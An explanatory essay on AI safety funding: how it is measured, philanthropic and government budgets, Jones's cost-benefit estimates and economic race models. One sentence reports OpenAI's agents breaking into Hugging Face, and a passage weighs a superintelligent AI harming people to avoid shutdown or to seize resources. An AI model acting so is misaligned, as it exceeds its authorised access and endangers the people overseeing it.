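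A better record would need a common accounting method. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes one. Each company would log every job it runs, including the chip-hours used and details such as the type of work, the user and the model. It would weight the chip-hours by type of chip, because newer chips do more work per hour. It would then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and publish the totals. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company that isn't pacing spends 66% of its compute on capability research, and one that is pacing spends 20%.

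Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would have a strong reason to cheat. They think further auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. That might be accurate enough to tell 66% from 20%, but it would be much less useful for checking a safety share of 6% if the error is a percentage of all the compute.

Somebody would also have to decide which jobs count as capability work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would count doubtful cases as capability work because they think letting real capability research escape a limit is much worse than restricting some harmless work by mistake. They also want a rule that still works when companies relabel their projects. The simplest such rule would count everything an AI company does as capability work,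 but they reject it, partly because they think a company should be free to move compute into safety.

Their definition suits a speed limit, but it would measure safety spending poorly. It would count a lot of useful safety work as capability work, and it treats jobs that need little compute as negligible, even though some safety research needs hardly any.

### What philanthropies give

Philanthropic records are more detailed. The table gives each funder's AI safety giving in 2025 and its likely giving in 2026, as of mid-2026. The figures come from the funders' grant lists, websites and announcements, and several for 2026 are extrapolations.

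| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the 2025 figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 226 public grants from two of its funds |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Money it directed, much of it from other donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 89 grants |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Giving on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems |
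| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 27 grants from one research programme |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | No AI safety grants that year |

Coefficient Giving gave about three quarters of the 2025 total. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Its AI safety grants averaged about $1.8 million. The total leaves out any grants it did not publish. Its spending on AI safety has grown sharply from about $73 million in 2022, when it was called Open Philanthropy.

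The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Most of its grants aim to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, but they fund much more than research. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches, so some of the $35 million supports campaigns for restrictions. Schmidt Sciences, funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, is closer to a conventional science funder. Its safety programme pays for foundational research, mostly at universities, while much of its other AI giving speeds up capabilities or beneficial uses.

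The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the hardest to classify. It plans to give away $1 billion across all causes in 2026 and had announced $130 million in grants by midyear. The $250 million in the table is a guess at how much of the $1 billion will go to what the foundation calls AI resilience, which includes model safety but also biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Counting only alignment and interpretability would give a much smaller number.

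The forecasts are unreliable. For example, the roughly $350 million expected for Longview comes from doubling half a year's growth in the running total on its website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. If much of that growth came from a few very large gifts in the spring, the forecast would be much too high.

If all the forecasts came true, the six funders would give about $1.75 billion in 2026, more than three times as much as in 2025. This total counts some money twice, because funders give to one another and Longview may recommend a grant that another funder pays for. The trend is still upward. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated the whole field's spending at about $9 million in 2017.

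### Pledged, granted and spent

A donor can pledge money years before a foundation grants it, and the recipient may take several more years to spend it. These stages are easy to mix up. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy gave $11 million to a research centre at Berkeley to spend over five years. A database that records the whole grant in 2021 shows a jump that year and nothing in the next four, though the centre's researchers worked throughout.

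Funding reported by recipients can overlap with funding reported by donors. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had obtained over $30 million in commitments during 2025. It planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the following year, so much of that money had not yet been spent on research. Its supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so adding FAR.AI's $30 million to those funders' totals would count the same dollars twice.

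Pledges can also fail. The FTX Future Fund started in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and promised about $32 million to AI safety projects by August. When FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund closed, and many recipients of its later grants had to return the money.

### The Anthropic listing

The largest pledges now come from people who own shares in AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% for every 50% the company's value rises above a set baseline. The Associated Press valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading on 19 November, which would make the initial 5% worth about $87 billion.

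That is more than 160 times what the five funders gave to AI safety in 2025, but very little of it may reach safety researchers. The possible uses Anthropic mentions are large donations to nonprofits, payments to specific groups of people, and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic says it does its safety and interpretability research inside the company because that work also has commercial value. The fund could still give to outside safety researchers, but the announcement doesn't commit it to doing so.

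The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, which chose this form so it could switch between different kinds of giving. American law requires private foundations to pay out a minimum each year but sets no such minimum for ordinary companies, so anyone hoping for the money has less assurance that it will be paid out. Anthropic rules out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

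Anthropic's founders and employees may matter more for safety research. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that about half the employees are in a scheme where the company matches the shares they pledge. Anthropic says that these promises together cover roughly 20% of its shares. That is about $350 billion at the first-day valuation, which the donors could give to anything they regard as charitable.

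Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, estimated that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). This modelled projection covers all charitable causes. Up to 2023, Open Philanthropy had given about 12% of its funding to AI safety. If the new donors did the same, the field would receive $4.8 billion a year, about nine times the 2025 figure. If they gave 1%, it would receive $400 million, the amount Coefficient Giving alone provided in 2025.

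Stan points out that if AI shares come to pay for much of AI safety research, the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies will rise and fall with the value of those companies. Some of this scrutiny comes from donor-funded nonprofits such as Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving and was one of two outside groups OpenAI brought in to investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A crash in AI shares would reduce funding for safety researchers just when struggling developers might be cutting their own safety teams. Donors can reduce this risk by selling their shares early and holding the money in something else, though they would miss any later gains.

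### Government budgets

Public budgets are easy to find but hard to compare. The British government gave an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that later became the UK AI Security Institute. Congress set aside up to $10 million in its 2024 appropriations for what is now the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The European Commission allocated about €46.5 million to set up the EU AI Office.

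These were start-up sums for different periods, so adding them together would not give annual spending. The three bodies also do different jobs. The British institute runs experiments and funds outside researchers, while the American centre mainly develops standards and tests models. The EU AI Office is largely a regulator. A lawyer there who checks a company's paperwork may make AI safer but isn't doing safety research.

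Science agencies fund some research directly. The US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on safe AI systems for 2023 and 2024, of which Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million. The British institute's Alignment Project also combines public money with contributions from companies and others. Counting all the money in both programmes as government spending would therefore overstate what taxpayers paid.

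Safety spending is even harder to identify in broader programmes. In 2022 Britain's national research funder, UKRI, announced £117 million to train doctoral students in AI. It expected the money to support at least 500 students, in fields from medicine to agriculture and defence, with responsible and trustworthy AI as one theme among many. Some of those students will do safety research, but it is impossible to tell from the announcement how many.

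University spending is probably the least certain part of total spending on AI safety research. A 2023 estimate put academic funding for AI safety between $220,000 and $64 million a year, a nearly 300-fold range that results mostly from different choices about whose work to count. The low figure counted only academics with ties to effective altruism, a movement that encourages donors to use evidence to do the most good and that supplied many of the field's early funders. The high figure also included other academics.

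### Researchers and papers

Headcounts avoid some of these problems because people's salaries vary less than their computing bills. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that organisations working on AI safety employed about 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy and other non-technical work, compared with estimates of 300 and 100 in 2022. The number of technical researchers doubled in those three years, while the main philanthropic budget grew more than fivefold.

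Several things could explain the difference. Salaries and compute have become more expensive, and some of the new money went to policy groups and training programmes. Grants may also take time to turn into hires, as at FAR.AI. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, but they show that growth in spending is a poor guide to growth in the number of researchers.

The count also depends on who describes their work as AI safety. An academic who studies why image classifiers fail in fog might contribute to the field without using the term.

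The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2% of AI research papers published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety. That share may be low given the risks, but it is much larger than many spending ratios suggest. Papers cost less than training runs, and a university group can write several with very little compute. Developers also keep some of their work secret, particularly on capabilities. The estimate also predates most of the growth in both safety funding and the AI industry.

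### Why one map finds $2.9 billion

The best-known broad count comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping groups that warn of AI catastrophe. In November 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported Weiss-Blatt's finding that a small group of donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. By October 2026, the total on Weiss-Blatt's map had reached about $2.9 billion.

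The $1 billion and the $535 million in 2025 measure different things. The $1 billion was a running total over many years. It also covered much more than research, since the map includes hundreds of nonprofits, university laboratories and blogs, some of which campaign for strict regulation or a moratorium. Weiss-Blatt wants to know how much money supports a set of ideas, so it makes sense to include a campaign group or a magazine. An estimate of how many alignment experiments the money buys should exclude them.

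Changing the period alone can produce most of the gap. Open Philanthropy gave about $307 million to AI safety from 2017 to 2023. Adding the $535 million from 2025 and the $1.75 billion expected in 2026 brings the total to about $2.6 billion, even with 2024 left out. Weiss-Blatt may well have calculated the $2.9 billion differently, but hidden donors aren't needed to explain a total near that size, and more than half of a cumulative total can come from a single year of expected giving.

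The conservative Bull Moose Project went further. According to the New York Post's account, quoted in the commentary *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the project reported that a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. The Post presented this as spending by AI "doomers". The commentary calls that deceptive, with good reason if the total includes the donors' gifts to other causes, as it very probably does. Open Philanthropy had given away about $2.6 billion by 2023, and 88% of it had nothing to do with AI safety. The project also counted $611 million in gifts to political candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organisations. That figure is closer to spending on AI safety research, but it still includes campaign donations.

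### Comparing safety with capability spending

People who argue for more safety funding often quote a ratio, such as $1 on safety for every $10,000 on capabilities. Such ratios are effective slogans, but they can take almost any value depending on which spending is counted as safety and which as capabilities.

The ratio of Anthropic's safety research compute to the rest of its research compute is about 1 to 16, according to its own figures. The ratio of the five funders' $535 million to the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026 is about 1 to 93. It falls to 1 to 5,000 if only Schmidt Sciences' $10 million is counted as safety funding.

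For the $535 million to give a ratio of 1 to 10,000, capability spending would have to exceed $5 trillion a year, far more than anyone spends on AI. The ratio is possible only if safety is defined much more narrowly and capabilities much more broadly. Someone might, for example, compare $50 million for research on controlling superhuman AI with $500 billion for data centres, chips and power. That comparison isn't necessarily dishonest, but much of a data centre's work is answering customers' questions, which nobody would call capability research.

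The more defensible comparisons, such as Anthropic's, use the same unit and the same organisation on both sides, and they also show a large gap. Anthropic, whose chief executive has called for frontier AI development to slow down, used about one sixteenth as much research compute on pure safety as on everything else. This doesn't prove that it spends too little on safety, because some of the other research also made its models safer and safety experiments often need little compute. But the gap is large enough that the case for more funding doesn't need the most dramatic ratios.

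### Whether donors buy influence

Critics object that a handful of rich people pay for most of the field outside the companies. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and argued in November 2025 that its "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI. Roytburg reports that Sacks cited as evidence a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Weiss-Blatt made a more careful argument that the movement is top-down and only looks grassroots.

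The donors and their defenders reply that the funding reflects a real concern. Open Philanthropy told Fortune that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks, and that much of its work supports scientific and technological progress. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, argued that the network is more fragmented than its critics think. Adelstein also pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasise. It therefore seems unlikely that the donors are running a propaganda campaign.

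Sacks is right that the money is concentrated, since Coefficient Giving alone supplied about 75% of the 2025 total. But the poll does not support the conclusion he draws from it, because differences in media, politics or recent experience of economic growth might explain the gap between China and the United States. Sacks, a venture capitalist who favours light regulation, also has an interest in the argument.

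Concentrated funding can distort research even if the funder doesn't try to promote its views. When one foundation provides most of the money, young researchers learn which ideas it favours, and nonprofits may hesitate to criticise it or companies close to it. This distortion is hard to measure because there is no record of the projects that nobody proposed.

Conflicts of interest are easier to document. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* examines SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI developers. Its main funder is Tallinn, who also led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and is an observer on Anthropic's board. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on projects including its rating method, and SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. However, SaferAI has downgraded companies, which is evidence that its ratings are not simply favours. The article objects that an early investor in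 a drug company would have to disclose the connection before paying for an evaluation of its drug, while no regulator requires such disclosure in AI safety.

That complaint is persuasive, and evaluators could easily address it by publishing who funds them, what shares those funders own and who advises on their methods. The company's stock market listing makes this more urgent. It will probably bring in many new donors and make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tallinn, but many of those donors will have made their money from the company whose models they are paying others to examine.

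## Cost-benefit estimates of how much to spend

Economists estimate how much would be worth spending on AI safety using cost-benefit analysis, which governments already apply to things like road safety and pollution limits. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), gives the best-known estimate. It concludes that in most of the scenarios it considers, the United States could justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. That is about $310 billion a year, almost 600 times what the five large philanthropic funders gave to AI safety in 2025.

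His broader point, that society probably spends too little, is more credible than the 1% figure, which depends on an apparent mistake in the model's units and on a guess about how much spending can improve safety.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die this year. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It measures what people pay for small reductions in risk, not how much money anyone would accept to die.

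*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* explains that US agencies mostly infer the value of a statistical life from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people directly. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Jones uses $10 million.

Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The pandemic had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%, and the United States gave up about 4% of GDP as people cut back economic activity to avoid that risk. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so he suggests a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

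The comparison shows that people will give up a lot to avoid a risk of this size, but not that they gave up the right amount, as Jones acknowledges. The 0.3% also counts deaths that happened despite the precautions, whereas their benefit was the deaths they prevented. And as the economist Judith Chevalier points out in *Existential AI risk* (2025), people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves. Someone who pays for AI safety gets no more protection from extinction than someone who doesn't.

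### Why $100,000 per person is a ceiling

In his simplest calculation, Jones assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the next twenty years and that a life is worth $10 million. Avoiding that risk is then worth $100,000 per person, or $5,000 a year over twenty years. This is about 6% of US GDP per person, which Jones puts at around $85,000. He rounds the result down to 5%.

Removing the whole risk would be worth $100,000 per person, but a programme that removed a tenth of it would be worth only $10,000. If that programme cost $20,000 per person, people would be better off keeping their money, however bad extinction would be. Jones made the same point in his August 2025 slides, where he called the calculation incomplete without an estimate of how effective the spending is.

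Even a programme that could remove the entire risk might not be worth the full $100,000, because the last bit of risk usually costs the most to remove. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Gordon and Loeb's 2002 proof that, under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a computer security breach, the best budget never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. If AI safety follows a similar pattern, the ceiling in Jones's example drops to about $1,850 a year, or 2% of GDP per head.

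### How the model works

To get from a ceiling to a recommendation, Jones models a typical person who has income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. The risk arrives once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the baseline. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, V is the value of the life that remains if humanity survives, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. Jones links spending to risk with the function

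δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Because α is hard to judge intuitively, Jones derives it from ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, and φ and ξ are both one half. Spending a year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%.

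At the best level of spending, another dollar does equally good work in either use:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV.

The left side is what the person loses by consuming one dollar less, and the right side is the value of the extra chance of survival that dollar buys. If the right side is smaller even for the first dollar, the person should spend nothing.

### What drives the answer

With the baseline numbers, Jones finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how the results change when he varies one input at a time.

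| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations | Best share of GDP at a lower value | Best share of GDP at a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% | 8.3% (risk of 0.5%) | 23.2% (risk of 2%) |
| Fraction of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% | 5.9% (20%) | 20.8% (80%) |
| Fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% | 7.2% (20%) | 12.5% (80%) |
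| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million | 8.3% ($5 million) | 20.2% ($15 million) |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 | 16.9% (5 years) | 10.2% (20 years) |

In the model, higher risk always justifies more spending, but greater effectiveness doesn't always justify more. Spending a lot isn't worthwhile if it barely reduces risk, and it isn't necessary if a smaller budget can remove most of the removable risk. A longer time window lowers the annual share, mainly because the country has more years to do the work.

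The baseline counts only people alive today. Jones also tries giving weight to one future generation the same size as the present population, valuing each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. The best share then rises to 29.5%.

Some inputs justify no spending at all. Under Jones's approximate test, the best budget is zero if the product of three numbers is below 1: ξ, the number of years, and the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. The product falls to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, and to 0.6 if spending is only a fifth as effective, so the best budget is zero in both cases.

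Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input at random from its range. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about 65% of runs and zero in about 33%. Including one future generation raised the average to 18.4% and reduced the share of runs with a result of zero to 15%. Counting only the present generation but allowing risks of up to 10% gave an average of 20.7%, with zero in about 13% of runs. These percentages mostly reflect the ranges Jones chose, so they don't mean there is a 65% chance that the country should spend at least 1% of GDP.

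### A mismatch in the units

The baseline result, spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, can't be right as it stands. It would cost 158% of one year's GDP and remove only two thirds of the removable risk, but Jones estimates that removing all of that risk is worth only about 60% of one year's GDP. Each person would pay about $134,000 to lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

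The cause seems to be that the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods, and never converts between them. The country gets ten years of safety work, but the typical person pays for only one year of it.

Correcting this so that the person bears the cost in all ten years reduces the best budget to zero, both in the baseline and in every variation in the table. The variation with more effective spending comes very close to justifying some spending. Including a future generation brings the best budget back to about 5% of GDP.

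Higher risks also restore the case for large budgets. With the other inputs at their baseline values, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. Optimal spending is 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 5% and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. If spending were more effective, so that a year's GDP would eliminate 99% of the removable risk (the top of Jones's range), even a 1% risk would justify spending about 2% of GDP.

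The zero in the corrected baseline comes from the shape of the curve that Jones assumed, so it does not show that nobody should fund AI safety. On his curve, the first $100 billion removes about 0.2% of the removable risk, and the next $100 billion removes almost exactly as much. Real research programmes usually start with the most promising projects, so the first billions probably achieve much more than later ones.

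Jones has a rougher formula that allows for this. It multiplies the risk by the value of life and by an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. He suggests an elasticity of at least 0.01 is plausible, though this is also a guess. With a 1% risk and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the formula gives 1.8% of GDP. Spread over ten years to correct the units, this is about 0.18% a year, or roughly $55 billion. That is far below Jones's headline number but still about 100 times the philanthropic total for 2025.

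Jones has sometimes asked for less than his model implies. In the August slides he said that spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, was straightforward to justify. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) quotes him as saying that he can't name the right number but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Jones has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 as a paid employee of Anthropic, one of the companies whose risks he had estimated, according to a note with Jones (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of a later article. The 2025 paper came out more than a year before his leave began.

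### Risk estimates that are only opinions

There are no past human extinctions from which to estimate the risk from AI, so Jones relies partly on a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who discussed Jones's paper at a conference, lists reasons to doubt such estimates in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”* People tend to overestimate very small probabilities, and vivid scenarios seem more likely to them than dull ones. Lashkari also quotes critics who think the survey's questions and funding pushed respondents towards worrying about extinction.

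*The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter calling for more AI safety spending, collects other groups' forecasts of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The median was about 2% among superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) and 12% among AI experts. These forecasts cover most of a century, so they don't translate directly into Jones's ten-year window.

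Jones can reply that he deliberately chose a risk well below most expert estimates, and that a country doesn't need to be sure of a disaster before it pays to prevent one. This is a good answer to anyone who wants proof before spending anything, but it is less helpful for choosing a budget, because reasonable people disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 5%. With the units corrected, a 1% risk justifies no spending in the baseline, while a 5% risk justifies spending over 8% of GDP.

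Lashkari raises the possibility of ambiguity aversion, which means preparing for the worst plausible probability when nobody knows the true one. This could be a reason to spend more, but it could also be a reason to spend less, because nobody knows whether the spending works and in the worst case it does nothing.

In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans doubts that AI would cause human extinction. He argues that people won't threaten to shut down a superintelligent AI while it is economically valuable, so it would have no need to kill them in self-defence. But an AI might also harm people to get the energy and materials they depend on, even if no one threatened it.

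### What the money would buy

The weakest input is effectiveness, or how much risk reduction each dollar buys. When *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (more than a thousandfold) introduced Jones's paper to the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who had seen only a summary asked about this. Jones's model does include effectiveness, ranging from zero to almost complete success, but he has no measurements to narrow that range. The range also excludes the possibility that some safety work increases the risk, for example by helping developers build more capable models. The same commenter noted that many people in the field accuse one another of doing this.

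More recent work hasn't filled the gap. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models how a developer should divide its computing power, but acknowledges that the numbers rest on judgements about risk rather than estimated probabilities.

It is also unclear what counts as spending. Gans thinks the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI down dramatically. If so, most of the cost is the output people give up while they wait, and Jones's percentages are little help in setting research budgets. Jones leaves this open, and his slides list slowing down and focusing on narrow uses such as medical research among the possible strategies. Another economist, Justin Wolfers, is relaxed about the cost of a slowdown. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (2026), he argues that America's investment in AI amounts to only a year or two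 of GDP growth, so Americans should be more comfortable with possibly losing it.

### The next billion dollars

Funders usually decide whether to add another grant, rather than choosing between 0% and 1% of GDP. The average return on past spending can be a poor guide to what that grant will achieve. If a field's first $1 billion removed a lot of risk, the average return is high, but the next $1 billion may achieve little if the best researchers already have all the money they can use.

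Jones's condition for the best budget correctly compares the cost and benefit of the next dollar, but the benefit comes from his assumed curve. A funder can avoid the curve by asking how much the next $1 billion would have to reduce the chance of extinction to justify its cost. The United States has about 340 million people. At $10 million per life, an extra $1 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 3 in 10 million, even without counting the benefit to other countries.

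Safety research needs to reduce the risk of extinction only very slightly to justify its cost, which is the best argument for spending more than today. Nobody could observe so small an effect, so a funder has to judge whether a project would achieve it. A charity with better uses for its money should require a larger effect. For example, if a donor values everyone in the world equally and could save lives for $5,000 each through health programmes, $1 billion of safety research would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 40,000 to do as much good.

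Spending this much quickly would also be difficult. About 1,100 people worked at AI safety organisations in 2025, so $310 billion would have come to about $280 million for each of them. In a discussion of the paper, Lashkari put all US investment in AI at around 1% of GDP, the same as Jones's minimum. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a New York Times column, suggests that the money could also pay for computing power and for lawyers and diplomats to negotiate treaties. That would help, and a government could raise its budget gradually instead of spending 1% of GDP in the first year. But a gradual increase works much better if the danger is twenty years away than if it is five. Estimating how fast the field can grow requires evidence on how much funding it can absorb, which Jones's model does not include.

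### How much governments pay to avoid extinction

Chevalier agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly, but she doubts that the value of a statistical life predicts what governments will pay to prevent extinction. She tests this against spending on asteroid defence, since an asteroid could also kill everyone. By her rough estimate, the United States spent about $3 billion and lowered the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out its population by about 12 in a million. This implies that the government valued each American life at about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark.

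At that value, Jones's simple example gives $375 per person a year, or about 0.4% of GDP. Chevalier's estimate of the risk reduction is a guess, and her calculation describes what governments do rather than what they should do. They might be underspending on asteroids as well. She suggests this could happen because voters find it hard to judge very small probabilities and because every country benefits when another pays. She expects free-riding to be worse for AI, because a country that ignores the risk can also profit from developing AI faster.

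### Other estimates

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2025) reach even larger numbers than Jones. They estimate how much consumption people would give up every year, forever, to guarantee a safe and very rich future with AI. In one of their main examples, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Even for a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction fifty years later, they would give up at least 10%.

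The numbers are so high partly because people in this model stand to lose an economy that might grow by 30% a year. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in safety research is "colossal". But they calculate the value of eliminating the risk without accounting for how much of it research would remove. Their percentages are therefore upper limits, like Jones's $100,000, and don't show that spending 10% of consumption on research would be worthwhile.

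Shulman and Thornley start from particular policies instead. They propose a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion. They judge that it would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Even when they value each life at only $7 million and discount the benefit by 7% a year for ten years, the benefit comes to $646 billion. Their best guess is a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

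Like Jones, they had to guess how well the programme would work, but their method shows how little AI safety research would need to achieve to justify a realistic budget. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade, and at the same rate that part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000. These budgets vary a lot. The $10 billion comes to $1 billion a year, which is less than philanthropic funders alone expect to give in 2026.

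## Economic models of safety, speed and competition

Jones's model treats the United States as one careful person deciding how much to spend on safety. In practice, rival developers make many of the decisions, and any of them can respond to better safety research by developing AI faster. Researchers have modelled this response since at least 2013, but with very little data. Their models are therefore mainly useful for working out when more safety funding would reduce the danger and when competition would cancel the benefit.

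### Cutting corners to win

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that the first advanced AI will be extremely powerful. Each team in their model therefore wants to finish first and will skimp on safety if it has to. They solve the model for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choices.

A simplified example with two teams shows how competition can reduce safety. Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI turns out safe. A team's speed is its skill minus its safety level, and the faster team wins. One team's skill is 0.3 higher, and both teams know this. If the weaker team cares only about winning, it will drop its safety level almost to zero. The stronger team will then lose if its safety level is much above 0.3, so it wins with an AI that has about a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

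The outcome is better if the teams are less hostile. If the weaker team values its rival's safe success half as much as its own, the stronger team can raise its safety to 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. To overtake it, the weaker team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, and a 30% chance of its own success is worth no more to it than a 60% chance of its rival's.

More teams raise the chance of disaster because the best two are likely to be closer in skill. If skills are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the gap between the best two averages a third with two teams and a sixth with five. If the teams care only about winning, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%. *Racing to the precipice* similarly shows that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

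Armstrong and his co-authors were more surprised to find that information also increases the danger. In the example, the weaker team takes the greatest risk it can because it knows it is behind. A team that didn't know its position would have more reason to keep its AI safe, since it might already be winning. Later work mostly suggests the opposite. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports that, in a 2022 model, making capabilities public lowers the risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

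These results also depend on who suffers from a disaster. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers spend resources on safety in every round of the race. Careless ones don't, so they move faster but may lose everything they have gained. Only the careless developer bears that risk, which gives it a self-interested reason to be careful. This assumption fits a company that loses its customers after a security breach, but it fits a loss of human control over AI much less well, because careful rivals would suffer too.

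### Racing at a loss

Firms may keep racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work) even when they expect to lose money by it. In a hypothetical example, four firms are equally likely to build AGI first. There is a 50% chance that the winner's system causes a disaster, which costs every firm $10 billion. Otherwise the winner gains $30 billion. Each firm loses $1.25 billion on average, but all four stay in the race because a firm that quit would lose $5 billion on average. The other three would carry on, and the chance of disaster would still be 50%.

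With only two firms, each would expect to gain $2.5 billion. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a similar critical number of firms in a fuller model, where each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Below that number, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, they race even though they expect AGI to hurt them. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, Dziuda says they do so "because other firms are racing."

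In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, it also lowers the risk of disaster, because firms that expect to gain from AGI have something to protect and spend more on safety as well as speed. When there are more firms than that, extra resources raise the risk. A government that gave compute to every developer in a crowded race could therefore make a disaster more likely, even if each developer used some of it for safety.

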